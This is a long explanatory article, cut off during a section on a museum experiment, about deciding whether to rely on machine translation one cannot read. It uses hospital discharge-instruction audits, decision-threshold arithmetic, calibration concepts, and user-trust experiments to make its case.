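# Deciding whether to rely on machine translation in a language you cannot read

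## The decision to rely on a translation you cannot check

Machine translation (MT) is the automatic translation of text or speech from one language into another, by a dedicated system such as Google Translate or a general language model such as ChatGPT. Google reported in April 2026 that more than a billion people a month use its products for help with translation, and that they translate around a trillion words. Some of these people know both languages and only want a word or phrase. Others know only one and have to decide whether to act on a translation they cannot check directly.

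A doctor in an American emergency department who cannot read Chinese might have to discharge a patient who reads only Chinese. The English discharge sheet gives the diagnosis as epilepsy with breakthrough seizures, meaning seizures that occur despite treatment. It recommends restarting two anti-seizure drugs, zonisamide and carbamazepine, and taking a third, clonazepam, as a "bridge" for one week. The doctor pastes this into Google Translate, gets Chinese text, and must decide whether to give it to the patient.

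In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed 65 physicians who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from real discharge instructions. The physicians said whether they would give each sentence's machine translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, and to ignore the risk of lawsuits. Three bilingual physicians separately judged the Chinese. In one sentence, about epilepsy, they found a diagnosis of "seizure of seizure" and a garbled name for the clonazepam course, errors that a doctor who cannot read Chinese would not see. They rated the clinical risk as life-threatening, the highest level on a five-step scale.

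Google has since switched to Gemini, its language model, for text translation between English and nearly 20 languages, including Chinese, according to The Decoder's *Google's new live translation beta uses Gemini to preserve tone and rhythm*. The system may well translate the epilepsy sentence correctly today, but the doctor would still have no way of knowing.

### Blind senders and blind readers

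The doctor is a blind sender, meaning she can read the source (the original text) but not the output (the translation). She knows what she meant and which phrases matter most, and she can reword the English and try again. She can pick out digits in the Chinese and perhaps a drug name in Latin letters, and she can notice if the length looks wrong, but she cannot tell whether the translation reads smoothly or is gibberish.

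The doctor's patient can read the translation but not the original. He will notice a clumsy phrase or an instruction that clashes with what the nurse told him, but he will not notice a missing sentence or a clear, sensible instruction that has been mistranslated, because he has nothing to compare it with. He also bears the consequences of the doctor's decision to rely on the translation.

A check that helps people who cannot read the translation may be useless to people who cannot read the original. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked English speakers whether Spanish versions of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. One of the aids they tried was backtranslation, in which a machine translates the output back into the source language. They note that this would not suit people who read only the target language.

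The ability to check a translation is a matter of degree. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) describes a surgeon, one of 20 clinicians interviewed, who used Google Translate only for Spanish because it was the only language in which she could see whether the result was right. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seeing a source from being able to evaluate a translation against it, since a source can be too difficult for a reader even when all of it is visible.

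### Why a wrong translation can read well

Fluency is how natural and well formed a translation is, whatever its content. Adequacy is how fully and correctly it conveys the meaning of the source. A translation can be high in one and low in the other because of how current systems produce text.

A system first splits the source into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into numbers. It then writes the output one token at a time. At each step the model calculates how probable every token in its vocabulary is, given the source and the output so far, and picks a likely one:

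P(output | source) = P(token 1 | source) × P(token 2 | source, token 1) × …

Each new word depends on both the source text and the half-written translation. The half-written translation has a strong influence because the system was trained on huge quantities of well-formed text. When the source gives only a weak signal, perhaps because a term is rare or the training data contained little of that language, the system still chooses a plausible next word from patterns in the target language. The sentence reads smoothly either way, and nothing in this basic procedure compares its finished meaning with the original.

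Deng and colleagues repeat an example from an earlier audit of discharge instructions. The English told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until speaking to the kidney doctor. In a hospital, to hold a drug means to stop giving it. The Chinese output clearly told the patient to keep taking it, probably because "hold" has a double meaning.

Other errors have no visible cause in the source. *M²PO* (2025), a paper on training translation models, divides failures of faithfulness into hallucinations, where the model fabricates content, and omissions, and notes that fluency often masks both. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) calls hallucination a well-known but atypical problem, but *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found it prevalent when language models translated Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages,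 into English. In many cases the entire output for medical conversation was invented, and some of it was on topic, which makes it harder to catch. *ELR-1000* (2025), a dataset from speakers of endangered languages in India, has a milder case that an English reader would have no reason to doubt. In the translation of a recipe, a star fruit and fish curry became a dish of bamboo shoot and fish, and a gas stove replaced the cook's mortar and pestle.

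Machine translation is much better for major languages. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models across many languages, found that most preserve meaning competently where training data is plentiful. But readers have also lost a warning sign, because early machine translation was often clumsy enough to put them on guard. Mao and colleagues argue that fluency may no longer separate good translations from poor ones, now that nearly all of them read well.

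### Trust and reliance

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. For a single translation, trust amounts to a belief about how likely the output is to be right. Reliance is behaviour, such as a doctor handing over the translation.

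Whether people rely on machine translation (MT) depends only partly on how much they trust it. A family doctor told Deng and colleagues of turning to Google Translate "out of sheer desperation" at six in the morning, after 15 minutes on hold for an interpreter of a rare language. The doctor relied on it despite having little trust in it. A kidney specialist in the same study would probably have used a human translator when a patient had to give consent, because "nobody would back me up for the Google Translate", so liability mattered as well as accuracy. Inferring what either doctor believes about MT from how often they use it would give a partly wrong answer.

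Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. People who overtrust a system believe it is more reliable than it is, and the corresponding behaviour is overreliance. In Lee and See's example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is believing a system is less reliable than it is. It leads people to turn down useful help, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers. People seem prone to overtrust language models. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants judged how likely a model's answers were to be correct, and on multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

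Lee and See add that trust should be specific to the function in use and the situation at the moment. For MT, this means the language pair and the kind of text. Deng and colleagues warn that people may carry trust built up in a well-served language over to a poorly served one. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) raises a similar worry about Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app with built-in translation. Users tried the feature on symbolic messages whose meaning they already knew, and success there could persuade them that it works equally well on languages they cannot read. The study raises this as a possibility but did not measure it.

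### Why MT differs from other AI advice

In a typical experiment on AI advice, a participant reads a defendant's profile and predicts whether the defendant will be arrested again. The participant then sees an AI's prediction and chooses between the two. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this setup to define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two predictions differ. They state that this definition assumes the person can make their own prediction.

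A definition of reliance based on disagreement between a person and the machine doesn't apply to a sender who can't read Chinese, because she has no translation of her own to compare with the machine's. Her only independent evidence is indirect, such as knowing that drug names tend to cause trouble.

The Chinese output also contains no advice on whether she should give it to a patient, whereas a prediction of re-arrest bears directly on what the participant has to decide. Ki and colleagues note that MT output in general lacks such advice. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) therefore gave participants a more realistic choice between accepting each machine-translated sentence and giving up part of their reward for a professional retranslation. Outside the laboratory, the alternative to relying on MT may be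 an interpreter, a delay, or saying nothing, each of which also has drawbacks.

### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability that the translation is correct. Let b be the benefit of using a correct one and h the harm of using a wrong one, both measured against not using it. Relying on the translation then brings, on average,

p × b − (1 − p) × h

which is above zero exactly when

p > h / (h + b)

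*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the rule's use in medicine to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treatment and H is its net harm. This is the same expression rearranged. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how much the threshold can vary. Doctors may treat malaria on a modest suspicion, because delay can kill, but they want near-certainty before starting chemotherapy.

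Now suppose that a user is 95% sure of a translation. The values that follow are invented, to show the arithmetic.

A museum visitor has a machine translation of a sign about a vase, and the translation has a 95% chance of being correct. Learning what the vase is has a benefit of 1, and being misinformed about it has a harm of 1, so relying on the translation is worthwhile if its chance of being correct is above 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Relying on it has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the visitor should do so.

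Suppose a doctor has a machine translation of a drug dose and is 95% sure it is correct. An interpreter can write out the same instruction within the hour, so the benefit of having a correct translation now is only 1, while the harm from a wrong dose is 99. The doctor would need to be more than 99/(99 + 1), or 99%, sure to rely on the translation. At 95%, the expected value of relying on it is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, so the doctor should wait for the interpreter. Being 95% sure justifies relying on a translation only when the harm is less than 19 times the benefit.

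The answer can change when the alternative changes. If no interpreter is available before morning, a correct written dose is worth far more, say 20. The added harm of a wrong one is smaller, say 80, because a patient with nothing in writing may get the dose wrong anyway. The threshold drops to 80%, and handing over the sheet is worth 19 − 4 = 15, even though the translation is no better than before.

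Real values of b and h are much harder to settle. Jacobs and colleagues asked postgraduate students with health care experience to divide 100 points between the harm of acting wrongly and the harm of wrongly holding back. Two groups weighing the same decision about HIV treatment arrived at thresholds of 24% and 46%. There is little reason to expect closer agreement about a discharge sheet.

The decision depends on the probability that the whole text is correct, which can be much lower than the probability for a single sentence. If each sentence on a ten-sentence sheet has a 95% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the whole sheet has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power). The translation also has to be correct for its purpose. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026), the AI translated "doorway" in a safety message as *puerta*, the ordinary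 Spanish word for a door, and most participants chose the wrong action as a result.

### Why calibrated belief is not enough

A user can have the right level of trust on average and still decide badly. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, separate calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a source is right 60% of the time and someone assigns 60% confidence to every answer, that confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to accept. Lee and See's related idea, resolution, describes how finely a person's trust reflects differences in capability.

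Suppose a doctor has 100 translated sentences, of which 90 are correct. She gains 1 point for each correct sentence she hands over and loses 19 for each wrong one, so handing over a sentence is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct is above 95%. She knows only the overall rate, so she gives every sentence a 90% chance, withholds them all and scores 0. Handing them all over would have scored 90 − 10 × 19 = −100.

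If she could sort the sentences into 50 that are 98% reliable and 50 that are 82% reliable, the average would still be 90%, and her beliefs would be no better calibrated than before. But she could now send the better half, with 49 correct sentences and one wrong, and score 49 − 19 = 30. If she sent 50 chosen at random, she could expect 45 correct and five wrong, for a score of −50. She would rely on MT equally often in both cases, so the 80-point difference would come entirely from which sentences she picked. Guo and colleagues' framework distinguishes this kind of loss, which comes from relying in the wrong places, from the loss caused by relying too much or too little overall.

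Even a well-calibrated judge must reject many good translations to avoid bad ones if their confidence only weakly separates the two. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that got 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence was well calibrated but only moderately separated right answers from wrong ones. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The simulation concerned a machine's confidence in its answers to factual questions, but the same arithmetic applies to a person deciding which translations to rely on.

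### Scoring decisions and confidence together

Experiments on MT need a way to score what people decide. Mehandru and colleagues, and after them Ki and colleagues, use confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA), which adds the user's confidence when a decision is right and subtracts it when the decision is wrong:

CWA = (1/S) × Σ (sign × c/5)

S is the number of decisions, c is the confidence from 1 to 5, and the sign is +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. Handing over an adequate translation is right, and so is withholding an inadequate one. Suppose that a doctor makes three decisions:

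| Decision | Confidence | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hands over an adequate sentence | 5 | +1.0 |
| Withholds an inadequate sentence | 2 | +0.4 |
| Hands over an inadequate sentence | 4 | −0.8 |

The contributions add up to 0.6, and dividing by three gives a CWA of 0.2. If she had given her mistake a confidence of 1, the score would have been 0.4. Ki and colleagues report CWA on this scale, which runs from −1 to 1. Mehandru and colleagues appear to report the same quantity multiplied by 100, so 0.2 becomes 20.

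People who are right more than half the time can raise their expected CWA by reporting more confidence, so a high score is not quite the sign of well-calibrated confidence that both teams take it to be. Someone with a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.4 by always reporting a confidence of 5, but only 0.24 by reporting a more honest 3. A rise in CWA can therefore mean better decisions or the same decisions made with more confidence, so it helps to look at plain accuracy as well.

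Both measures count withholding a good sentence and handing over a dangerous one as equal errors, whatever the stakes, which amounts to setting h equal to b and the threshold at 50%. That threshold would suit the museum sign but is far too lenient for discharge instructions. Mehandru and colleagues also report separately how often physicians caught the translations with higher clinical risks.

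## How often medical translations fail, and what the alternative is

Whether a doctor trusts machine translation too much or too little depends on how often it is wrong. Medical researchers have mostly measured this through audits. They run clinical text through a translation system, show the source and the output to people who read both languages, and ask them to identify the errors and judge how badly each could hurt a patient.

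In audits from 2025 and 2026, the share of machine-translated discharge sheets with a dangerous or clinically important error ranged from zero to 97%. Much of that variation comes from the language, but some comes from the translation system, the kind of text, and how serious an error has to be before the judges count it.

### Early audits of Google Translate

In a 2019 study, Khoong and colleagues had professional translators check Google Translate's versions of emergency department discharge instructions. They found inaccuracies in 8% of Spanish sentences and 19% of Chinese ones, but potentially harmful errors in only 2% and 8%. The team concluded that machine translation could supplement written English instructions but not replace them, and that it should carry a warning.

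Spanish and Chinese are among the languages best served by machine translation. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira, Kreger and colleagues took 20 instructions that emergency staff in Los Angeles often write and translated them into seven languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers, none of whom worked in health care, explained aloud in English what each translation told them to do. The researchers found that the intended meaning had survived in 94% of cases for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, 82.5% for Korean, 82% for Chinese, 77.5% for Vietnamese, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian.

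A patient would probably notice that some of the translations were wrong. In Armenian, an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain became an instruction to take an anti-tank missile. In Chinese, a warning to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, became a warning to stop taking soybean, and a patient who noticed the error might still keep taking Coumadin. The Farsi worksheet ran from left to right, which made it illegible, but a doctor who couldn't read Farsi could easily have handed it to a patient.

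Only two volunteers judged the Armenian translations, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 38% and 71%. The order of the languages is more informative than the exact figures, and it has held up since. *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions* (Gotkine, 2024) reports a test of Google Translate and ChatGPT-4 on 20 standardised instructions for children's conditions. Both did about as well as professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole.

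### Discharge instructions in the newest audits

Standardised instructions are tidier than what doctors write. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) used 34 sheets that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued, divided into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. A machine and professional translators each translated every sheet into four languages, and other professional translators scored the results without knowing which translations were the machine's.

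The judges graded errors on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 harms the patient, 2 impairs care, 3 delays care and 5 has no effect. The team counted grades 1 to 3 as clinically important. The judges gave a 1 to a translation in which a nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach, became a "test tube" whose position parents should check before each feeding. They gave a 2 to one in which the changes in sensation to expect after surgery became "changes in poetry."

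| Language | Faulty sections, machine | Faulty sections, professional | Faulty sheets, machine | Faulty sheets, professional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the machine translations had as many faulty sections as the professional ones. In Somali, they had about seven times as many, and only one of the 34 machine-translated sheets was free of clinically important errors.

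The machine was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system. The hospital chose it over a language model after a small trial, partly because staff feared hallucinations. Staff also tried to improve it with the hospital's own translated leaflets: 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Only the Vietnamese translations improved, and the vendor didn't offer this option for Somali.

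Language models have done better, though mostly in easier tests. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency discharge instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, the figures were about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate, according to *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review of AI interpreting in health care. Kong and colleagues put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less.

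For Chinese, one audit found clinically important errors in 88% of sheets, while another found potential harm in at most 6%. The systems and texts differed, but the definition of harm probably matters too. Martos and colleagues' judges found clinically important errors in 59% of the Chinese sheets that professionals had translated. It is unlikely that more than half of professional translations endanger patients, so the judges probably set a low bar for calling an error clinically important. A study at CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, examines whether current evaluation methods can reliably establish that a translated sheet is safe.

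Comparing machine and human translations within one audit is therefore safer than comparing percentages across audits. In the Seattle audit, the same judge scored both versions of each sheet, so a judge's strictness affected both scores. The comparison may still be slightly biased against the machine translations, because the judges could sometimes have recognised their style.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Emergency physicians wrote four instruction sheets of five to seven sentences each, and hospital translators scored the Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese translations. ChatGPT-4 produced no potentially harmful text, but Google Translate and Copilot each did so in two of the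 four Albanian sheets and one of the four Portuguese sheets, often by getting an abbreviation wrong.

That result is encouraging, but it rests on 12 translated sheets. If ChatGPT-4 made a harmful error in 22% of sheets, it would have about a 5% chance of translating 12 without one (0.78^12). *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* cites a larger, less reassuring evaluation of 400 translations by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Accuracy varied between languages, and there were potentially harmful errors even though the judges generally found the translations readable.

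All of these audits are out of date, because researchers need a year or more to collect translations, find judges and publish. By December 2026, newer models had replaced ChatGPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer models probably make fewer errors, but nobody can tell from these studies how many fewer, least of all in Somali.

### From sentence to sheet

Even a low error rate per sentence adds up over a whole sheet. At the 2% that Khoong and colleagues found for potentially harmful errors in Spanish, and if errors are independent, the chance that a 20-sentence sheet contains at least one is

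1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about 33%. At the Chinese rate of 8% it is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A system that mistranslates a drug's name once will probably do so every time the name appears. A sheet full of abbreviations may also have many more errors than a plainly written one. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors affects fewer sheets.

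The share of sheets with at least one error depends on how tightly the errors cluster. With a 2% sentence error rate and 20 sentences to a sheet, there are on average 0.4 errors per sheet. If no sheet had more than one error, 40% of sheets would be faulty. If every faulty sheet were wrong in all 20 sentences, only 2% would be faulty. If errors were independent, the figure would be 33%, close to the top of that range.

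The Seattle data allow a rough check because they include rates for both sections and sheets, with about 4.4 sections per sheet. If errors were independent and all sheets equally long, the section rates for machine translation would imply that 26% of Spanish sheets, 90% of Vietnamese sheets and 96% of Chinese sheets were faulty. Martos and colleagues found 24%, 82% and 88%. For professional translators, the same calculation predicts 26%, 47% and 61%, while the actual rates were 12%, 38% and 59%.

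Assuming that errors are independent therefore overstates the number of faulty sheets, though not by much for the machine. Part of the gap comes from sheet length rather than clustering. The sheets ran from 76 to 1,177 words, and a few very long ones can contain many of the errors while short ones have none. The gap is biggest for the professionals' Spanish translations, where all ten faulty sections were on four sheets. The machine also had ten faulty sections, but they were spread over eight sheets. Twice as many families would therefore have taken home a faulty sheet from the machine, even though its section error rate was the same. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

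If a machine mistranslates the template for a diagnosis, every family with that diagnosis may get the same wrong instruction. Doctors built 27 of the 34 Seattle sheets entirely from templates. But a hospital can pay a professional to translate a template once and reuse the translation for years, leaving the machine only the sentences written for a particular patient.

### Spoken translation

Doctors also use these tools to talk to patients, and speech gives a system more chances to fail. The system has to recognise the words before it can translate them, and people rarely talk in finished sentences. In *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice*, Cronin, Kelly and colleagues (2025) searched the literature up to 2024 and found no evidence that anyone had tested Google Translate for patient safety in live consultations with refugees and migrants.

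Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues have since measured Google Translate's accuracy on real clinical speech, though not in live use (*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, 2026). They took 14 passages from recordings of American doctors, keeping each "um" and false start. A researcher read each passage into the Google Translate app in early 2026, and an interpreter for each of six languages translated the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the source then translated all the results back into English. Two researchers looked for discrepancies, and a clinician decided which ones mattered.

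The app's translation was clinically wrong in 28 of 84 cases (33.3%), and the interpreters' in four (4.8%). In one error, an instruction that applied every morning "even if you don't have a headache" was translated as "If you don't have a headache every morning." In another, the translation of a test for autoimmune disease referred to "self-prevention".

| Language | App, clinically wrong (of 14) | Interpreter, clinically wrong (of 14) |
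| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

The Amharic row shows how much depends on the individual interpreter. The interpreters had all completed a four-week course, but none held national certification, and the Amharic interpreter did only slightly better than the app. The study also used only 14 passages per language, so two errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 43%. The clinician saw only the English back-translation, so an error by the second translator could count against the app or the interpreter.

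Machine translation did better in a test with scripted speech. Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, compared an app built at their own institution in Houston with certified interpreters, using English and Spanish dialogues from an ear, nose and throat clinic. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the recordings from 1 to 5. The app scored close to the interpreters on meaning (4.70 against 4.82) and medical terms (4.75 against 4.81), but much lower on spoken fluency (3.72 against 4.86).

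The clinicians also rated their confidence in using each translation with patients, and the app scored 4.22 against 4.82. This difference is much larger than the difference in the scores for meaning. The app's stilted delivery may have made the clinicians trust it less than its accuracy warranted. If so, a better synthetic voice could raise their confidence without improving the translations' accuracy.

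Language models may translate messy speech better because they can use context. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the three tools on transcripts of 20 heart and lung consultations recorded at a hospital in Taiwan. Eight medical interpreters scored the translations for accuracy from 0 to 5. GPT-4o had a median of 5, while Google Translate and UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app that relies largely on Google's technology, had medians of 2.

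The gap is large, but it is not an error rate, because the interpreters scored only 40 of the 2,450 utterances in the consultations, and an investigator had selected those 40. The team had excluded any utterance that all three systems translated identically, which would include easy ones that all three got right. GPT-4o may have done so well partly because its instructions included who was speaking and what kind of clinic it was. It also worked from written transcripts, so it did not have to recognize speech.

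### Hospitals that are trying it

St James's in Dublin, one of Ireland's largest hospitals, booked interpreters 9,382 times in 2025 (Mc Donagh, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*). In July 2026 it was inviting quotes for a translation tool that frontline staff could use immediately when they urgently needed to make themselves understood, and in short appointments to ask quick questions about a patient's medical history.

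By December, the columnist Emerson (2026) was presenting AI translation as a good news story in the Irish Times, in *Lost in translation*, reasoning that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. The hospital does not appear to have published any error rates that would show whether it works there. The audits above are of limited help because none covered Ukrainian, Romanian or Polish, which together made up more than 40% of the hospital's interpreter bookings.

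Other hospitals are in a similar position. Southern Trust's *Pocket translation device improving patient care* (2024) announced that two emergency departments in Northern Ireland were piloting a handheld device that handles up to 108 languages. The trust said the device was helping to improve communication, but the number of languages it handles is not evidence of how well it translates any of them. Lagonsin's *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (2026) reports that Monash Health in Melbourne is developing and evaluating a live translation tool with the company Heidi, starting with ten languages. Of the network's patients, 45% use a language other than English at home.

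Staff can't reliably tell whether the tool works, because they know only one of the two languages in each exchange. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live machine interpreting in which health professionals said they had achieved their goals in over 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the quality of communication in only 54%. Neither figure measures how often the translation was right. To measure that, a hospital would have to record a sample of conversations and have bilingual judges score them.

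### What patients get otherwise

The alternative to a machine-translated sheet is often nothing in the patient's own language, so an error rate of 24% for Spanish sheets is less alarming than it sounds. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English got discharge instructions in that language. Imperial College London describes a similar gap at London hospitals, where staff often give patients information about medicines and follow-up care in English or through informal, unverified translation.

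Professional translation is better in most languages, but it is slow. Martos and colleagues say hospitals can sometimes get a translated sheet back within 90 to 120 minutes, but that it more often takes several days. By then a family may already have given the wrong dose or missed a warning sign. Professional translations also contain errors, as the Seattle figures show.

For instructions written for one patient, Taira and colleagues recommend giving the patient the English sheet and having an interpreter go through it aloud. Before the call ends, the doctor asks the patient to explain the instructions back. This is probably the best option when a phone interpreter is available, as in most American hospitals. But the patient will have nothing they can reread at home unless someone there knows English.

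That someone is often a relative, who may also interpret in the hospital. Feinberg and colleagues cite evidence that relatives and untrained staff make clinically consequential errors more often than professional interpreters. But none of the audits here gave a relative the same text as the machine, so we can't tell from them which is safer. The answer surely depends on the language. A bilingual daughter is very unlikely to get 92% of the sections wrong, as Azure did in Somali, but in Spanish she might well do worse than the machine.

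The threshold rule, p > h/(h + b), makes the comparison more exact. Here p is the chance that a sheet is sound, b is the benefit of a sound sheet, and h is the harm of a faulty one, with both measured against what the patient would otherwise get. In Seattle, 26 of the machine's 34 Spanish sheets were sound, so giving a patient one would be worthwhile if a faulty sheet did less than 3.25 (26/8) times as much harm as a sound sheet did good. In Somali, one sheet in 34 was sound, so the limit would be 1/33.

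The same rule gives a limit of 14/20, or 0.7, for the professionals' Chinese sheets. Hospitals would then have to withhold professional translations whenever a faulty sheet did as much harm as a sound one did good. Few people would accept that, probably because many sheets with a clinically important error are still better than no sheet. A patient who reads one garbled line about a possible delay in care may still learn when to come back and which tablets to take. For such a sheet h is small or even negative, so the share of faulty sheets overstates the danger of both machine and professional translation. Sheets with an error like the misplaced feeding tube matter most, and they are much rarer than faulty sheets in general if Kong and colleagues' figures are a guide.

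If a Spanish-speaking patient would otherwise leave with instructions only in English, refusing a machine translation is probably underreliance, especially if an interpreter has already explained the instructions. Refusing Azure's Somali translation was reasonable even when there was no alternative. Chinese and Vietnamese are harder to judge, because it depends on which system the doctor has and whose definition of harm one accepts.

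## Experiments on how unaided readers judge translations

The harm a mistranslation does depends partly on whether anyone notices it. The judges in the hospital audits could read both languages, but most people who rely on machine translation can't. Researchers have given such people a mix of good and bad translations, without help judging them, to see which ones they believe and act on. Nearly all of these studies put participants in the position of a blind reader.

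### Clumsy wording and wrong meaning

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, ran what they believed was the first study of user trust in machine translation. They showed 89 American adults five translations of news stories. After each one, participants rated their trust in the translation and in the system, then saw a human translation of the same passage and said whether their trust had changed. Everyone saw the same good translations except in the fourth round, when 29 people saw another good one, 32 saw one that was hard to read, and 28 saw one that read well but was misleading.

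The researchers expected the misleading translation to reduce trust the most. In an earlier experiment on recognising faces, people who accepted a computer's wrong suggestion lost much more trust in it than people who rejected one. Someone who believes a misleading translation and then sees a human translation is in much the same position as the people who accepted the wrong suggestion.

Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after participants saw the hard-to-read translation. It fell by only 0.21 after they saw the misleading one, a drop not significantly different from the change in the control group. Trust in the misleading translation itself went from 3.00 to 3.11 after participants had seen the human version that contradicted it.

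Many participants may not have noticed that the machine translation contradicted the human one. Martindale and Carpuat had checked that participants took the wrong meaning from the machine translation, but they didn't check what participants took from the human one. So the result could mean that people forgive a wrong meaning, or that they overlook it even with the right one in front of them. A reader who has only the machine translation is even less likely to notice the error.

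The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the hard-to-read translation. That text was fairly inaccurate as well as clumsy, and about half of its readers got a simple question about its meaning wrong, so some of the lost trust was deserved. By chance, 57% of the group that read the misleading translation had started with a good opinion of MT, against 31% of the group that read the hard-to-read one. The study used only one example of each error and about 30 people per group, so it is weak evidence about how much more fluency matters than adequacy.

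### When everything reads well

Readers could once reasonably judge a translation by how fluent it was. Martindale and Carpuat took their examples from a 2016 competition in which only 434 of 43,911 machine-translated segments, about 1%, were fluent but misleading. Fluency is a less reliable guide with language models, because their translations read well whether or not they are accurate.

Readers often can't tell an AI translation from a human one. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 avid readers to compare published English translations of French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions by AI agents. After reading about 8,000 words of each version, the readers correctly identified the AI version in 17 of 30 cases, little better than guessing. To decide, some looked for em dashes, and some assumed that an AI wouldn't swear.

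The readers preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 side-by-side comparisons of short passages, so there was a difference to notice. They also tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. But they were judging literary quality rather than accuracy, and they had two versions to compare, whereas someone reading a translated letter from a landlord has only one and no reason to suspect it.

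Mao and colleagues tested whether people notice lost content when they can see the source. The 306 participants, nearly all native English speakers, thought they were using a working translator that turned English into Chinese and back, but the researchers had prepared every output. One version was a ChatGPT-4 paraphrase designed to be easy to read. In the other, a researcher had restored material that the paraphrase had simplified or dropped. Participants rated translation quality from 1 to 7.

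| Source text | Easy-to-read version | More faithful version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple stories | 5.27 | 5.85 |
| Marcus Aurelius, *Meditations* | 5.21 | 5.23 |

Participants rated the faithful version of the simple stories higher and trusted the system more after reading it. Neither quality ratings nor trust differed reliably between the two versions of the *Meditations*, although the easy version had lost far more of the source. The easy version scored 0.14 and the faithful one 0.45 on a scale where 1 means that source and output share all their content words.

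A single rating of overall quality can't show whether participants missed the omissions or noticed them and liked the simpler text anyway. The study also used only two texts of each kind, and the researchers tested the two versions in different periods between August 2023 and February 2025. Still, participants had both texts in their own language, an advantage that someone who can't read one of the languages in a translation lacks, and with the harder text it made no visible difference to their ratings.

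### The museum experiment

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people to use translations to make a decision, which participants in the studies above did not have to do. At Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. Each visitor got four short Spanish messages with English translations. For each message, they rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures matched the place in the message, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

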